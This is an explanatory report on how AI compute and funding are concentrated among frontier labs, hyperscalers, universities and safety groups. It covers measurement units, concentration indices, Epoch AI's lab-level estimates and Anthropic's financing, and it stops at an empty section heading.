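# The concentration of compute and funding among AI companies, universities and safety research groups

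## What is being measured, and how is concentration expressed as a number?

Artificial intelligence research requires compute, meaning the capacity of the specialised chips used to research, train and run models, and money to pay for chips and people. A handful of companies hold most of both, while universities and safety research groups have far less. The size of the gap depends on what is measured, and published figures that look alike often measure different things.

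Frontier labs are the companies, or company divisions, that train the most capable general models. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI progress, covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Epoch AI would in principle include the leading Chinese labs, which compete on capability with less compute, but it started with the American developers it knew best. An academic group is usually a professor with some doctoral students and postdocs, who share a university cluster, apply for time on a national supercomputer or rent cloud capacity with grant money.

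Safety research groups sit inside labs, universities, nonprofits and government institutes, so they overlap with the other two groups. Adding the totals for labs and safety groups would therefore count a safety team at Anthropic twice, and outsiders seldom see how much compute the lab allocates to it. The three groups also report in different units, and converting between them requires assumptions. Labs disclose dollars and gigawatts, academics tend to count chips or hours of machine time, and safety nonprofits report grants and staff.

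### The H100-equivalent

AI chips vary so much in power that a plain count of them is close to useless. The common unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip. Epoch AI takes the number of operations on 8-bit numbers that a chip can perform each second according to its specification, and compares that with the H100's 1,979 trillion:

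H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ 1,979 trillion)

A seventh-generation TPU, a chip Google designs for itself, equals about 2.3 H100 equivalents (H100e), and an Amazon Trainium2 chip equals about 0.66.

Training runs fall well short of a chip's peak performance, so Epoch AI applies a utilisation rate when it estimates the computation used to train a particular model. A fleet's H100e total doesn't include this correction, and it also leaves out memory, though chips spend much of their time waiting for data. *Hardware Assumptions and Units*, an online reference book, gives the H100 and the newer H200 the same 16-bit peak, so they count the same in H100e, but it lists memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes a second for the H100 and 4.8 for the H200.

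Customers pay more to rent an H200 than an H100, although both count as one H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) cites August 2025 rental prices of $1.60 an hour for an H200 and $1.30 for an H100. The unit matches prices more closely for Nvidia's later GB200, which counts as 2.53 H100e and rented for $3.30 an hour, or $1.30 per H100e. The H100e is therefore a rough guide to what buyers think a chip is worth, with an error of perhaps a fifth where memory matters.

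The choice of number format can distort comparisons even more. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the GB200, can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, at a higher rate. The think tank IFP estimated that, without chip exports or smuggling, the United States would have between 21 and 49 times as much AI compute produced in 2026 as China. The range is wide because Blackwell chips can be counted at either their 4-bit or their 8-bit speed.

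H100e totals also don't reflect whether the chips are in one place. A thousand H100s wired into one cluster can train models that would be impractical to train on the same chips spread across two hundred university departments.

### Owned, running, used

Epoch AI counts chips by owner and, separately, by user. A chip that Anthropic rents from Amazon, for example, is listed under Amazon in the first count and under Anthropic in the second, so adding the two counts together would include it twice. OpenAI and Anthropic rank near the top among users but barely appear among owners, because they own almost none of the chips they use.

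"Google's compute" could mean what the company owns, what it has running or what is available to Google DeepMind, and these amounts differ widely. By Epoch AI's median estimates, Google owned about 5.0 million H100e at the end of 2025. About 3.4 million of those were running, and about 1.6 million were available to Google DeepMind, while the rest went to cloud customers and to products such as advertising. The DeepMind figure is uncertain, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

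The numbers of owned and running chips differ because chip makers book a sale when they hand over the hardware, sometimes to a firm that assembles servers, and installation can take weeks or months more. This delay matters because the world's stock of AI compute is growing fast. It roughly tripled in 2025, which is growth of about a third each quarter, so a delay of one quarter removes about a quarter of the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025, with 16 million in operation if the lag is one quarter and 12 million if it is two. A lab running 2 million H100e would have a tenth of the chips sold worldwide, but an eighth of those in operation under the one-quarter lag and a sixth under the two-quarter lag.

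"Use" is also imprecise. Epoch AI defines it as the capacity available to a developer, so a rented chip that stands idle still counts. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, on capacity that OpenAI does not control. Counting that capacity as OpenAI's could raise OpenAI's total by up to a quarter.

Labs also divide their compute between research and serving customers. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving users. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between the two. Academic groups serve almost no users, so it is fairer to compare their compute with a lab's research share than with its total. Counting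 only research compute lowers these labs' totals by at most a factor of two, which matters when comparing two labs but much less when comparing a lab with a university department.

Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found that most research compute goes to experiments and other work outside the final training run. Comparing a university's chips with the training cost of one famous model, as people often do, therefore leaves out most of what the lab spends on research compute.

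### Stocks, flows and promises

Everything in the previous paragraphs measured in H100e is a stock, an amount that exists on a given date. Spending is a flow, an amount per quarter or per year. A university that bought a cluster three years ago has a stock and almost no flow. A nonprofit that rents cloud capacity has a flow and owns nothing. The rental price links the two:

capacity in H100e = yearly spending ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760)

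Dividing annual compute spending by the hourly price of a GPU, and then by the 8,760 hours in a year, gives the number of GPUs that the money can keep running. Epoch AI uses this calculation to estimate Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2024, at a price of about $1.95 an hour. At that price, a group with $1 million a year for compute could run about 59 H100s continuously. It would probably get fewer, because the $1.95 price is based on an assumed discount for a very large customer.

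A company's share of spending can differ from its share of compute because buyers pay different prices. Epoch AI suggests that Google DeepMind's compute costs under $1 per H100e-hour, because Google uses mostly its own chips and pays no cloud company's margin. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was about 42 per cent of OpenAI's, yet an OpenAI memo, which is a rival's guess, put Anthropic's data-centre capacity at the end of that year at about three quarters of OpenAI's. Both figures could be right if Anthropic's chips were cheaper or if most of them arrived late in the year.

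Pledges are even harder to interpret. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports from the company's prospectus that Anthropic paid $5.6 billion for compute in the second quarter of 2026 and had committed between $542 billion and $567 billion to future compute and infrastructure. At that quarter's rate of spending, the commitments would take about 25 years to fulfill. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, uses the same prospectus and puts the commitments at $475 billion or more for cloud purchases, and as much as $750 billion with chip leases included.

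Some of the money may never be paid. In *Anthropic, Amended*, the consultancy Cape Fear Advisors (2026) counts $213.8 billion in arrangements that depend on another company's financing, facilities or approvals, or that carry termination rights. A five-year research grant announced as a single sum raises the same problem on a smaller scale. A table of shares needs a warning if it includes anything other than money paid within a stated period.

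### Three measures of concentration

Suppose that five organisations hold 100,000 H100e between them: 50,000, 20,000, 15,000, 10,000 and 5,000. The example is invented.

The top share is the simplest measure. Add up the holdings of the largest k holders and divide by the total T:

top share = (x₁ + … + xₖ) ÷ T, with the largest holder first

Here the largest holder has 50 per cent and the largest two have 70 per cent. The measure is easy to understand, but it does not reflect how the other holders divide the remainder.

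The Herfindahl index uses every holder. It is the sum of the squared shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

In the example, H is 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.0225 + 0.01 + 0.0025 = 0.325. H is the chance that the same organisation holds both of two chips picked at random, if the first is put back before the second is drawn. With n equal holders, H is 1/n, as the economist Gideon Rosenbluth pointed out in a 1955 chapter quoted by the blog Conversable Economist (2020). The effective number of holders is therefore 1/H, so the five unequal organisations are about as concentrated as 3.1 equal ones.

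Competition authorities usually state shares in per cent, which puts the index on a scale up to 10,000. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page calls a market highly concentrated above 1,800 points, or 0.18 on the scale used here, which corresponds to fewer than 5.6 effective holders. That threshold is for screening mergers between competing sellers, and nobody has shown that it is meaningful for the distribution of research compute.

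The Gini coefficient measures inequality over a whole population. Rank the holders from smallest to largest and compute

G = 2 × (1·x₁ + 2·x₂ + … + n·xₙ) ÷ (n × T) − (n + 1) ÷ n

In thousands of H100e, the sum in brackets is 5 + 20 + 45 + 80 + 250 = 400, so G = 800 ÷ 500 − 1.2 = 0.40. G is half the average gap between the holdings of two holders drawn at random, with repeats allowed, divided by the mean holding. With n holders, G cannot exceed (n − 1)/n, so the maximum for five holders is 0.8.

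Now add twenty tiny holders with 100 H100e each. Together they bring 2,000 H100e, about 2 per cent of the new total.

| Measure | Five holders | With twenty tiny holders added |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the largest holder | 50.0% | 49.0% |
| Share of the largest two | 70.0% | 68.6% |
| Share of the largest fifth of holders | 50.0% | 98.0% |
| Herfindahl index | 0.325 | 0.312 |
| Effective number of holders | 3.1 | 3.2 |
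| Gini coefficient | 0.40 | 0.86 |

When newcomers with very small shares are added, the Herfindahl index barely moves, because the squares of their shares are close to zero. The Gini coefficient more than doubles, because each newcomer counts as a full member of the population. The top share barely moves if one fixes the number of holders at the top, but rises sharply if one fixes their percentage. In the third row, the "largest fifth" was one organisation before the newcomers arrived and five afterwards.

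A Gini coefficient for academic compute depends on which academic groups are counted. Leaving out departments with no chips lowers it. The Herfindahl index is less sensitive to such omissions, but Macheel (2024), in an explainer for the University of Chicago's ProMarket, calls it a crude measure that relies critically on how one defines the market. A wider definition can lower it. Ownership data also often group many small companies together as "Other", which makes the index less certain, but the possible error is limited. If "Other" holds 20 per cent, its members add between almost nothing and 0.04 to the index, depending on how they divide that share.

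None of these measures shows whether the small holders have enough. If all twenty tiny organisations doubled their compute, the Gini coefficient would drop only from 0.86 to 0.84, even though each could run experiments twice the size.

### Heavy tails and the misleading mean

Adult heights cluster around a typical value, and no single person adds noticeably to the combined height of a thousand people. Other quantities, such as personal wealth or city populations, have a heavy tail, meaning that very large values are common enough to make up much of the total. In such a population, few members are close to the mean. Among the 25 invented organisations, the mean holding is 4,080 H100e, while the median, held by the organisation in the middle of the ranking, is 100, and twenty of the 25 hold less than a fortieth of the mean.

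The mean is also hard to estimate from a sample. A survey of ten of the 25 organisations, chosen at random, has a 60 per cent chance of missing the largest holder. The mean averages about 2,200 H100e in surveys that miss it and about 7,000 in those that include it. A survey of university compute can go wrong in the same way if a university with a very large cluster declines to answer. A bigger sample helps less than one might expect, because the next respondent may have more compute than all the earlier ones combined. The median is a safer measure of what a typical group has, but it is useless for estimating the total, which depends mostly on the few largest holders.

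## How is AI compute divided among the leading companies?

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Analysts call them hyperscalers because they run the largest fleets of data centres. All except Meta rent out much of their capacity.

### Who owns the chips

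Google held about a quarter of the world's AI compute, roughly 5.0 million H100 equivalents. As Epoch AI points out, it led because of its TPUs, which made up about 3.7 million of that. Meta held about 2.3 million. If the world total was 20 million, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had some 6.9 million between them. The world's stock tripled during 2025, so chip makers sold about two thirds of it that year. The five companies' combined share of 71 per cent therefore mostly reflects who was buying in 2025.

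Some posts put the hyperscalers' share lower. In a short note to newsletter readers, Epoch AI gave the five companies "about two-thirds", up from about 60 per cent. The lower figures probably come from a double count. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the researchers discovered they had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips under both Oracle and "Other", the category for owners they do not track separately. This inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e, or 5 per cent. Dividing the shares of 71 and 63 per cent by 1.05 gives 68 and 60 per cent, which fits the lower figures at both dates, though Epoch AI doesn't make this connection itself. However, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) already has "over 70%" and is dated nine days before the correction, so either someone edited that post later or the double count explains only part of the difference.

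No public register of chip owners exists, so Epoch AI estimates ownership by dividing each chip maker's sales among buyers, as its *Methodology* describes. It assigns all TPUs to Google, all Trainium chips to Amazon, and all Huawei chips to Chinese customers. Nvidia's chips, which make up most of the world's AI compute, are harder to assign. Nvidia told investors several times between 2024 and early 2026 that its four or five largest customers brought in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI splits that half using analysts' estimates, then compares the result with each company's capital spending.

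Analysts estimated that Meta accounted for about 11 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. If that figure had stayed the same in 2025, the share of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen while Meta was rapidly building AI data centres. The researchers thought this implausible and raised their estimate for Meta to about 13 per cent. Such adjustments change how many chips are attributed to each hyperscaler, but Nvidia's own statements limit how much the combined total can change, so the 71 per cent is more certain than any single company's share of it.

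The totals also have to agree with what chip makers disclose. Epoch AI's *Changelog* for the sales data reports that, after the researchers fixed a bug in their Nvidia model, it estimated more H100 and H200 shipments than Nvidia had reported. They raised their price assumptions slightly in response, and the total hardly changed.

### What the five labs had in December 2025

For the frontier labs, the relevant measure is the compute they can use, whether or not they own it. In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates for the five American developers it covers. The table gives its medians in millions of H100e, along with year-end 2024 figures from Epoch AI's documentation of the same models. Epoch AI considers it 90 per cent likely that each interval contains the true value.

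| Lab | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval, end of 2025 | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.39 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 4.5× |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 3.8× |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 5.7× |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 4.0× |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 3.0× |
| All five | 1.47 | 6.13 | | 4.2× |

The documentation gives a higher median for SpaceXAI in 2025, 0.635 million, from another run of the model, but the difference is too small to matter here.

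These are still the latest estimates for the individual labs. On 25 November 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page gave 9 September as the date of its last update, and the dataset's change log listed only the first release. The table is thus a year old, and a lab's compute can quadruple in that time. Anthropic has probably gained on OpenAI since then, because Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's compute spending is growing only threefold a year.

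### From gigawatts to chips

Labs rarely publish a list of their chips, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates their compute from observable quantities, such as electrical power or spending, and converts these into H100 equivalents (H100e) with a Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the lab's compute, and repeats this many times. The median result is the published estimate, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are the ends of the interval.

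OpenAI's compute is the easiest to estimate because the company has disclosed its power capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks the 1.9 gigawatts most likely refer to IT power, the most electricity that the computing equipment can draw. It allows a 10 per cent chance that OpenAI meant whole buildings, including the cooling, which would leave considerably less for the computers. It also allows for rounding and for errors in OpenAI's own number. After these adjustments, its median estimate is 1.95 gigawatts, slightly above the disclosed figure.

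Converting OpenAI's power capacity into H100e depends on which chips it has. A megawatt of H100s provides about 690 H100e, while a megawatt of the newer GB200s provides about 1,210. OpenAI doesn't publish its mix, so Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched what Nvidia was selling half a quarter to two quarters earlier, to allow for installation. This gives an estimate of 1.74 million H100e, or roughly 890 per megawatt.

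Spending provides an independent check on the power-based estimate. OpenAI reportedly paid $16.3 billion for cloud computing in 2025, which at the rental prices of the time would have given it about 1.64 million H100e by December, very close to the estimate from power. The estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 0.51 million from spending and 0.38 million from power. Epoch AI prefers the power figure because estimating capacity on a particular day from annual spending requires more assumptions.

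Anthropic has not disclosed its power capacity, so Epoch AI relies on a memo that OpenAI sent to investors in April 2026, which put the figure at 1.4 gigawatts. Both companies were then preparing to sell shares to the public, and Quartz (2026) reports that the memo described Anthropic as short of compute. Because OpenAI had a strong reason to understate its rival's capacity, Epoch AI's model uses a range of about 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. The model also assumes that about half of the power goes to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which deliver 754 H100e per megawatt, compared with 977 for the rest of the fleet. The average is 865 H100e per megawatt, so 1,377 megawatts gives 1.19 million H100e.

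There is better evidence for a lower limit on Anthropic's compute. Epoch AI estimates that the campus Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equal to 470,000 H100e. A second Amazon site, in Mississippi, probably added another 200,000. Anthropic also rented large numbers of Google's and Nvidia's chips, so its total must have been well above half a million even if the memo was badly wrong.

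SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because most of its chips were in Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, two data centres near Memphis that its parent company, SpaceX, has said a good deal about. Colossus 1 had 200,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100, and 30,000 chips from the newer Blackwell generation. Colossus 2 had 110,000 GB200s. Together they provided 554,000 H100e. The model adds 30,000 to 120,000 for rented capacity and assumes a one-in-three chance that part of the next phase of Colossus 2 was already running.

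### Why Google DeepMind and Meta are hardest to estimate

The uncertainty about DeepMind has less to do with the number of chips Google owns than with how Google divides them. Epoch AI's model gives DeepMind 46 per cent of the 3.4 million H100e that Google had running. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute served Google Cloud in 2025. Part of that half still counts as DeepMind's, because business customers buy access to its Gemini models through the cloud division. Epoch AI assigns DeepMind 35 per cent of the cloud half and 57 per cent of the internal half:

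0.50 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.57 = 0.46

Both percentages are largely guesswork, as the researchers acknowledge. For the cloud percentage, they reason that Google sold less AI to businesses than OpenAI or Anthropic did, so Gemini's business customers probably needed less than 1 million H100e. For the internal percentage, they look at Google's spending on "Alphabet-level activities", which is mostly shared AI research. This came to almost $17 billion in 2025, about nine tenths of what OpenAI spent on research and development. But Google also runs search, advertising, maps and translation on AI chips, and nobody outside the company knows how much computing power these use.

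Google's 50–50 split conflicts with an estimate by SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, that DeepMind's training used about 40 per cent of all Google's compute. Adding the chips that run Gemini for consumers would leave little of the internal half for search and advertising. Either the estimate is too high or Google's split measures something other than computing capacity, such as power or cost, and Google hasn't said which.

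It is also hard to tell how much of Meta's compute goes to its AI lab. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e, of which about 1.7 million were running. Epoch AI estimates that Meta Superintelligence Labs had about half of these, plus a small amount of rented capacity. The other half goes mainly to recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram. Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, but that summer it hired AI researchers at great expense and promised them "industry-leading levels of compute". Commentators on a podcast guessed that recommenders used 50 to 60 per cent of Meta's chips. Epoch AI settled on a range of 33 to 80 per cent for the lab and acknowledged that its choice relied on intuition.

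Most of the uncertainty in these estimates comes from guesses about how much of each company's compute goes to its AI lab. If the size of Google's fleet, the installed fraction and DeepMind's share vary independently within their published ranges, DeepMind's share accounts for about 60 per cent of the variance in the estimate on a logarithmic scale. For Meta, the lab's share of the owned fleet accounts for about 70 per cent. Better chip counts would improve the estimates only a little, whereas even a brief statement from either company about its internal allocation would help a great deal.

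Even if companies fully disclosed their compute use, analysts would still have to decide what counts as AI compute. Google DeepMind works on proteins and weather as well as Gemini, and some of its research ends up in Google's ordinary products. Epoch AI counts basic AI research and excludes core business such as advertising, but says it cannot cleanly separate the two.

### How firm is the ranking?

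The order of the companies in the table is uncertain. If the errors in the compute estimates are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the probability that OpenAI had more compute than DeepMind is about 0.6, and the probability that Anthropic had more than Meta's lab is about 0.7. The table's order is correct only if both are true, which has a probability of about 0.4.

Other comparisons are more certain. OpenAI is ahead of Anthropic with a probability of about 0.92, and Meta's lab is ahead of SpaceXAI with a probability of about 0.94. The first figure is probably too low, because it assumes that the errors in the two labs' estimates are independent. Epoch AI uses similar figures for the efficiency of Nvidia's chips in its models of both labs, so an error there would shift both estimates in the same direction without changing their order. Epoch AI also knows that OpenAI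 had raised about 50 per cent more money than Anthropic in 2025, and it judges that Anthropic was "almost certainly well behind".

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also warns that the intervals around two companies' ownership figures can overlap even when it is clear which company bought more Nvidia chips, because the total number Nvidia sold is uncertain.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's totals are also counted differently, which slightly favours Anthropic. Anthropic's total includes the chips that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to offer its models to their own customers, because Anthropic pays for them. These chips made up roughly a tenth of its compute in 2025. OpenAI's total probably leaves out the chips on which Microsoft ran OpenAI's models. Counting both labs' chips the same way would widen the gap between them, either by subtracting about 0.1 million H100e from Anthropic's total or by adding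 up to 0.4 million to OpenAI's.

### One index, two denominators

The Herfindahl index gives very different results depending on what the shares are shares of. Take the five labs alone, with 6.13 million H100e between them. Their shares are 28.4, 25.8, 19.4, 16.3 and 10.0 per cent, and

H = 0.284² + 0.258² + 0.194² + 0.163² + 0.100² ≈ 0.22

A score of 0.22 is about as concentrated as 4.5 labs of equal size. The lowest possible score for five labs is 0.20, so these five divide their compute fairly evenly. The merger threshold of 0.18 isn't useful here, because any group of five exceeds it.

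Uncertainty about individual labs hardly affects this result. Even if DeepMind had 2.55 million H100e, the top of its interval and far more than any other lab, the index would rise only to 0.24. The index is also 0.22 with the 2024 medians, although DeepMind was then slightly ahead of OpenAI and the five labs together had less than a quarter as much compute.

Epoch AI estimates that 16 million H100e were in operation worldwide, assuming a one-quarter installation lag. The same five labs' shares of that total are 10.9, 9.9, 7.4, 6.2 and 3.8 per cent, or 38 per cent combined. The squares of these shares, as fractions, add up to 0.033.

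The 0.22 measures how concentrated compute is among the five frontier labs, and it shows that none had pulled away from the others. It is the more relevant figure for anyone worried that a single lab will outspend the rest. The 0.033 covers the world's AI compute as a whole, and means that if one picks two units of capacity at random, there is a 3 per cent chance that the same frontier lab uses both. This figure, or simply the 38 per cent, is more useful for judging whether frontier labs have taken over the world's chips.

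The figure of 0.033 covers only the five labs, and a world index would also include the square of every other user's share. If no other user had more than OpenAI's 10.9 per cent, the remaining 62 per cent of world compute could add at most 0.62 × 0.109, or 0.067, so the full index would lie between 0.03 and 0.10.

Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated than their use, because renting spreads the chips of a few owners among many more users. Google's quarter of all chips sold adds 0.062 to an index of ownership concentration. Including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle raises the index to at least 0.115. This minimum assumes that Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle split their combined 6.9 million H100e equally.

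The world total is also uncertain. With a two-quarter lag it falls to 12 million, and the five labs' 6.13 million would be 51 per cent of it. This slightly overstates their share, because a longer lag also means that fewer of Google's and Meta's own chips were running. Adjusting for this lowers the five labs' total to about 5.6 million, or 47 per cent of the world total, and their contribution to the index is then 0.05. Epoch AI's judgement that the five labs probably had less than half of the world's compute therefore holds with either lag, though only narrowly with the longer one.

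### Growth since 2023

Only OpenAI has disclosed its capacity over several years. Epoch AI estimates that it had the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025, a seventeenfold rise in two years. Its electrical power grew 9.5-fold in that time. Better chips accounted for the rest of the increase by raising compute per megawatt about 1.8-fold.

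Estimates of the other labs' past compute are less certain. Epoch AI extended its 2025 guess at DeepMind's share of Google's compute back to 2024 with a wider margin, which puts DeepMind's compute that year between 0.21 and 0.78 million H100e. By the median estimates, the five labs' compute grew 4.2-fold in 2025, while the world's stock of chips tripled. Their combined use rose from about 22 to 31 per cent of all chips sold, whether installed or not. The share used by the three companies for which Epoch AI has better evidence, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, rose from 12 to 18 per cent, so the increase doesn't depend on the guesses about Google and Meta.

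### Research and serving customers

Outsiders only partly know how the labs divide their compute between research and customers. OpenAI used half of its compute for research and development, or about 900,000 H100e at the end of 2025. The research share was higher in 2024, before its products used so much of its compute. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training, which suggests that this work used more than 600,000 H100e if capacity was divided in the same proportions as spending.

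Anthropic is closer to OpenAI in research compute than in total compute. If Anthropic used three quarters of its capacity for research, the two labs had about the same amount of research compute, even though their totals differed by more than half a million H100e. DeepMind may have had the most. Alphabet's spending on shared AI research, combined with Google's lower costs, is weak evidence that DeepMind used around 1 million H100e for research. Epoch AI gives no comparable figures for Meta's lab or SpaceXAI, so a Herfindahl index of research compute would be guesswork for now.

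### What the figures leave out

Chinese labs are the most obvious omission from the figures on who uses compute, but the ownership data limit how much including them could change the overall division. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent of world compute at the end of 2025, or about 1 million H100e. A single Chinese lab with all those chips would have had about as much compute as Meta's lab. This first estimate excluded smuggled chips, which Epoch AI added later in April 2026, and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad.

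A different method gives China a larger share. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page summarises an October 2026 analysis of customs records, which estimated that 72 per cent of the AI compute produced since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips. These percentages are based on where chips are located, while the ownership figures are based on who holds them, so the two can differ. For example, an American company's data centre in Finland counts as Finnish by location but American by ownership.

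Nobody has published a full breakdown of the 62 per cent of operating compute that the five labs did not use. Part of it goes to Microsoft's and Amazon's own AI labs. Epoch AI knows little about how much these labs use, but it could be a lot, given the size of their parent companies. Smaller developers also use some, as do cloud companies that run open-weight models, which anyone can download. Other chips are used for video, robotics, biology or selecting advertisements.

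The ownership data have a similar gap for small owners. Hyperscalers own 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, China 5 per cent and SpaceX about 3 per cent, which leaves roughly a fifth for everyone else. Specialised cloud companies such as CoreWeave, which rents chips to OpenAI, own part of that fifth. The rest is grouped under "Other", which would include any chips owned by universities or public research institutes. The missing detail hardly affects the Herfindahl index, but it makes it hard to tell how much compute a typical small owner has.

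## How does money reach the frontier labs, and does having more bring in more?

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, and its prospectus is the most detailed account so far of how a frontier lab pays for its compute. The money has come from customers, private investors, cloud and chip companies, lenders and now the stock market. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab rely mainly on their parent companies' profits.

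### Customers, investors and parent companies

Until early 2026, customers paid for only part of Anthropic's compute. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that in the last quarter of 2025 the company earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure. Investors covered the rest. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) puts the 2025 operating loss at more than $8 billion. Revenue then passed compute spending in a single quarter.

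| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue ($ billion) | Compute and infrastructure ($ billion) | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.7 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Second | 11.6 | 5.6 | 2.08 |
| Third | 17.0 | 9.9 | 1.72 |

The second-quarter figures come from Tully, and the third-quarter figures are derived from data published by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. Subtracting these from the totals for the first half of the year and the first nine months gives the first-quarter figures.

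Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Hardly any of this was cash. Anthropic had issued convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. These became more valuable as the company did, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss. Excluding it and a few other non-cash items, Anthropic made an operating profit of $1.6 billion.

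Private investors have supplied far more than Anthropic has used. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts $141 billion raised in total, with $131 billion still on hand. One round in May 2026 brought in $65 billion, or 46 per cent of the total. OpenAI had raised $122 billion two months earlier.

*Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, November 2026) reports that the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for about $81 billion. The first day's closing price valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion. SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI, had gone public in June. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, expects OpenAI to follow in 2027.

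Parent companies' profits are large but no longer cover all their spending. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes a June 2026 projection that the five hyperscalers' combined capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that Alphabet and Meta were by then spending more cash than they took in. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab therefore also depend, indirectly, on their parents' savings and borrowing.

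### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Some of the labs' investors also sell them compute. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reports that Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic, with an option to invest up to $20 billion more. Anthropic in turn committed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on computing capacity from Amazon.

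Amazon's investment can thus return to it as cloud revenue. But even the full $25 billion would pay for at most a quarter of the promised purchases, so Anthropic has to find the rest elsewhere. Amazon also gains when other investors value Anthropic more highly. According to GeekWire, Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $9.5 billion to its profits in the third quarter of 2025.

OpenAI has a similar relationship with Microsoft. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites reported accounts in which OpenAI had revenue of $13.1 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, and paid close to half of those costs to Microsoft. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. The Information's *Anthropic Flexes Pricing Power as Its Customers Willingly Eat the Cost* notes that Microsoft, by its own count, has spent more than $100 billion on OpenAI, including data centres and other infrastructure. Most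 of Microsoft's spending was therefore on infrastructure.

Long-term contracts let suppliers build before a lab has the money to pay. Tully lists seven Anthropic contracts worth $630 billion, and the company must pay 70 per cent of that, or $441 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. Published totals differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, partly because some leave out leases. Parekh puts OpenAI's commitments at $750 billion. A lab would have to grow much larger to meet commitments of this size.

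Suppliers can also help a lab borrow. In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to spend $50 billion on American data centres, when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt to those plans, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026.

About $34.5 billion of the debt is for Google's TPU chips. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years and repays the lenders from the lease payments. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chip systems, can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the hardware. Broadcom then covers what lenders are still owed on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported limit of $29 billion.

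Lenders charge 5.75 per cent interest on $24 billion, the largest part of the debt that Broadcom guarantees, and 8.5 per cent on the $4.5 billion that it does not guarantee. On $24 billion, the difference is $660 million a year. Broadcom's guarantee accounts for only part of this, because the guaranteed lenders are also repaid first.

The other $15.2 billion is for five data centres. The developers lease them to a cloud company, Fluidstack, which supplies the capacity to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying rent. In return for its guarantee at one site, Google received the right to buy shares in the developer.

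A university or a small lab could hardly borrow this way. Broadcom and Google take on the risk because Anthropic buys so many of their chips, and no supplier has that much to gain from a customer that buys a few hundred.

### Do better models bring in more revenue?

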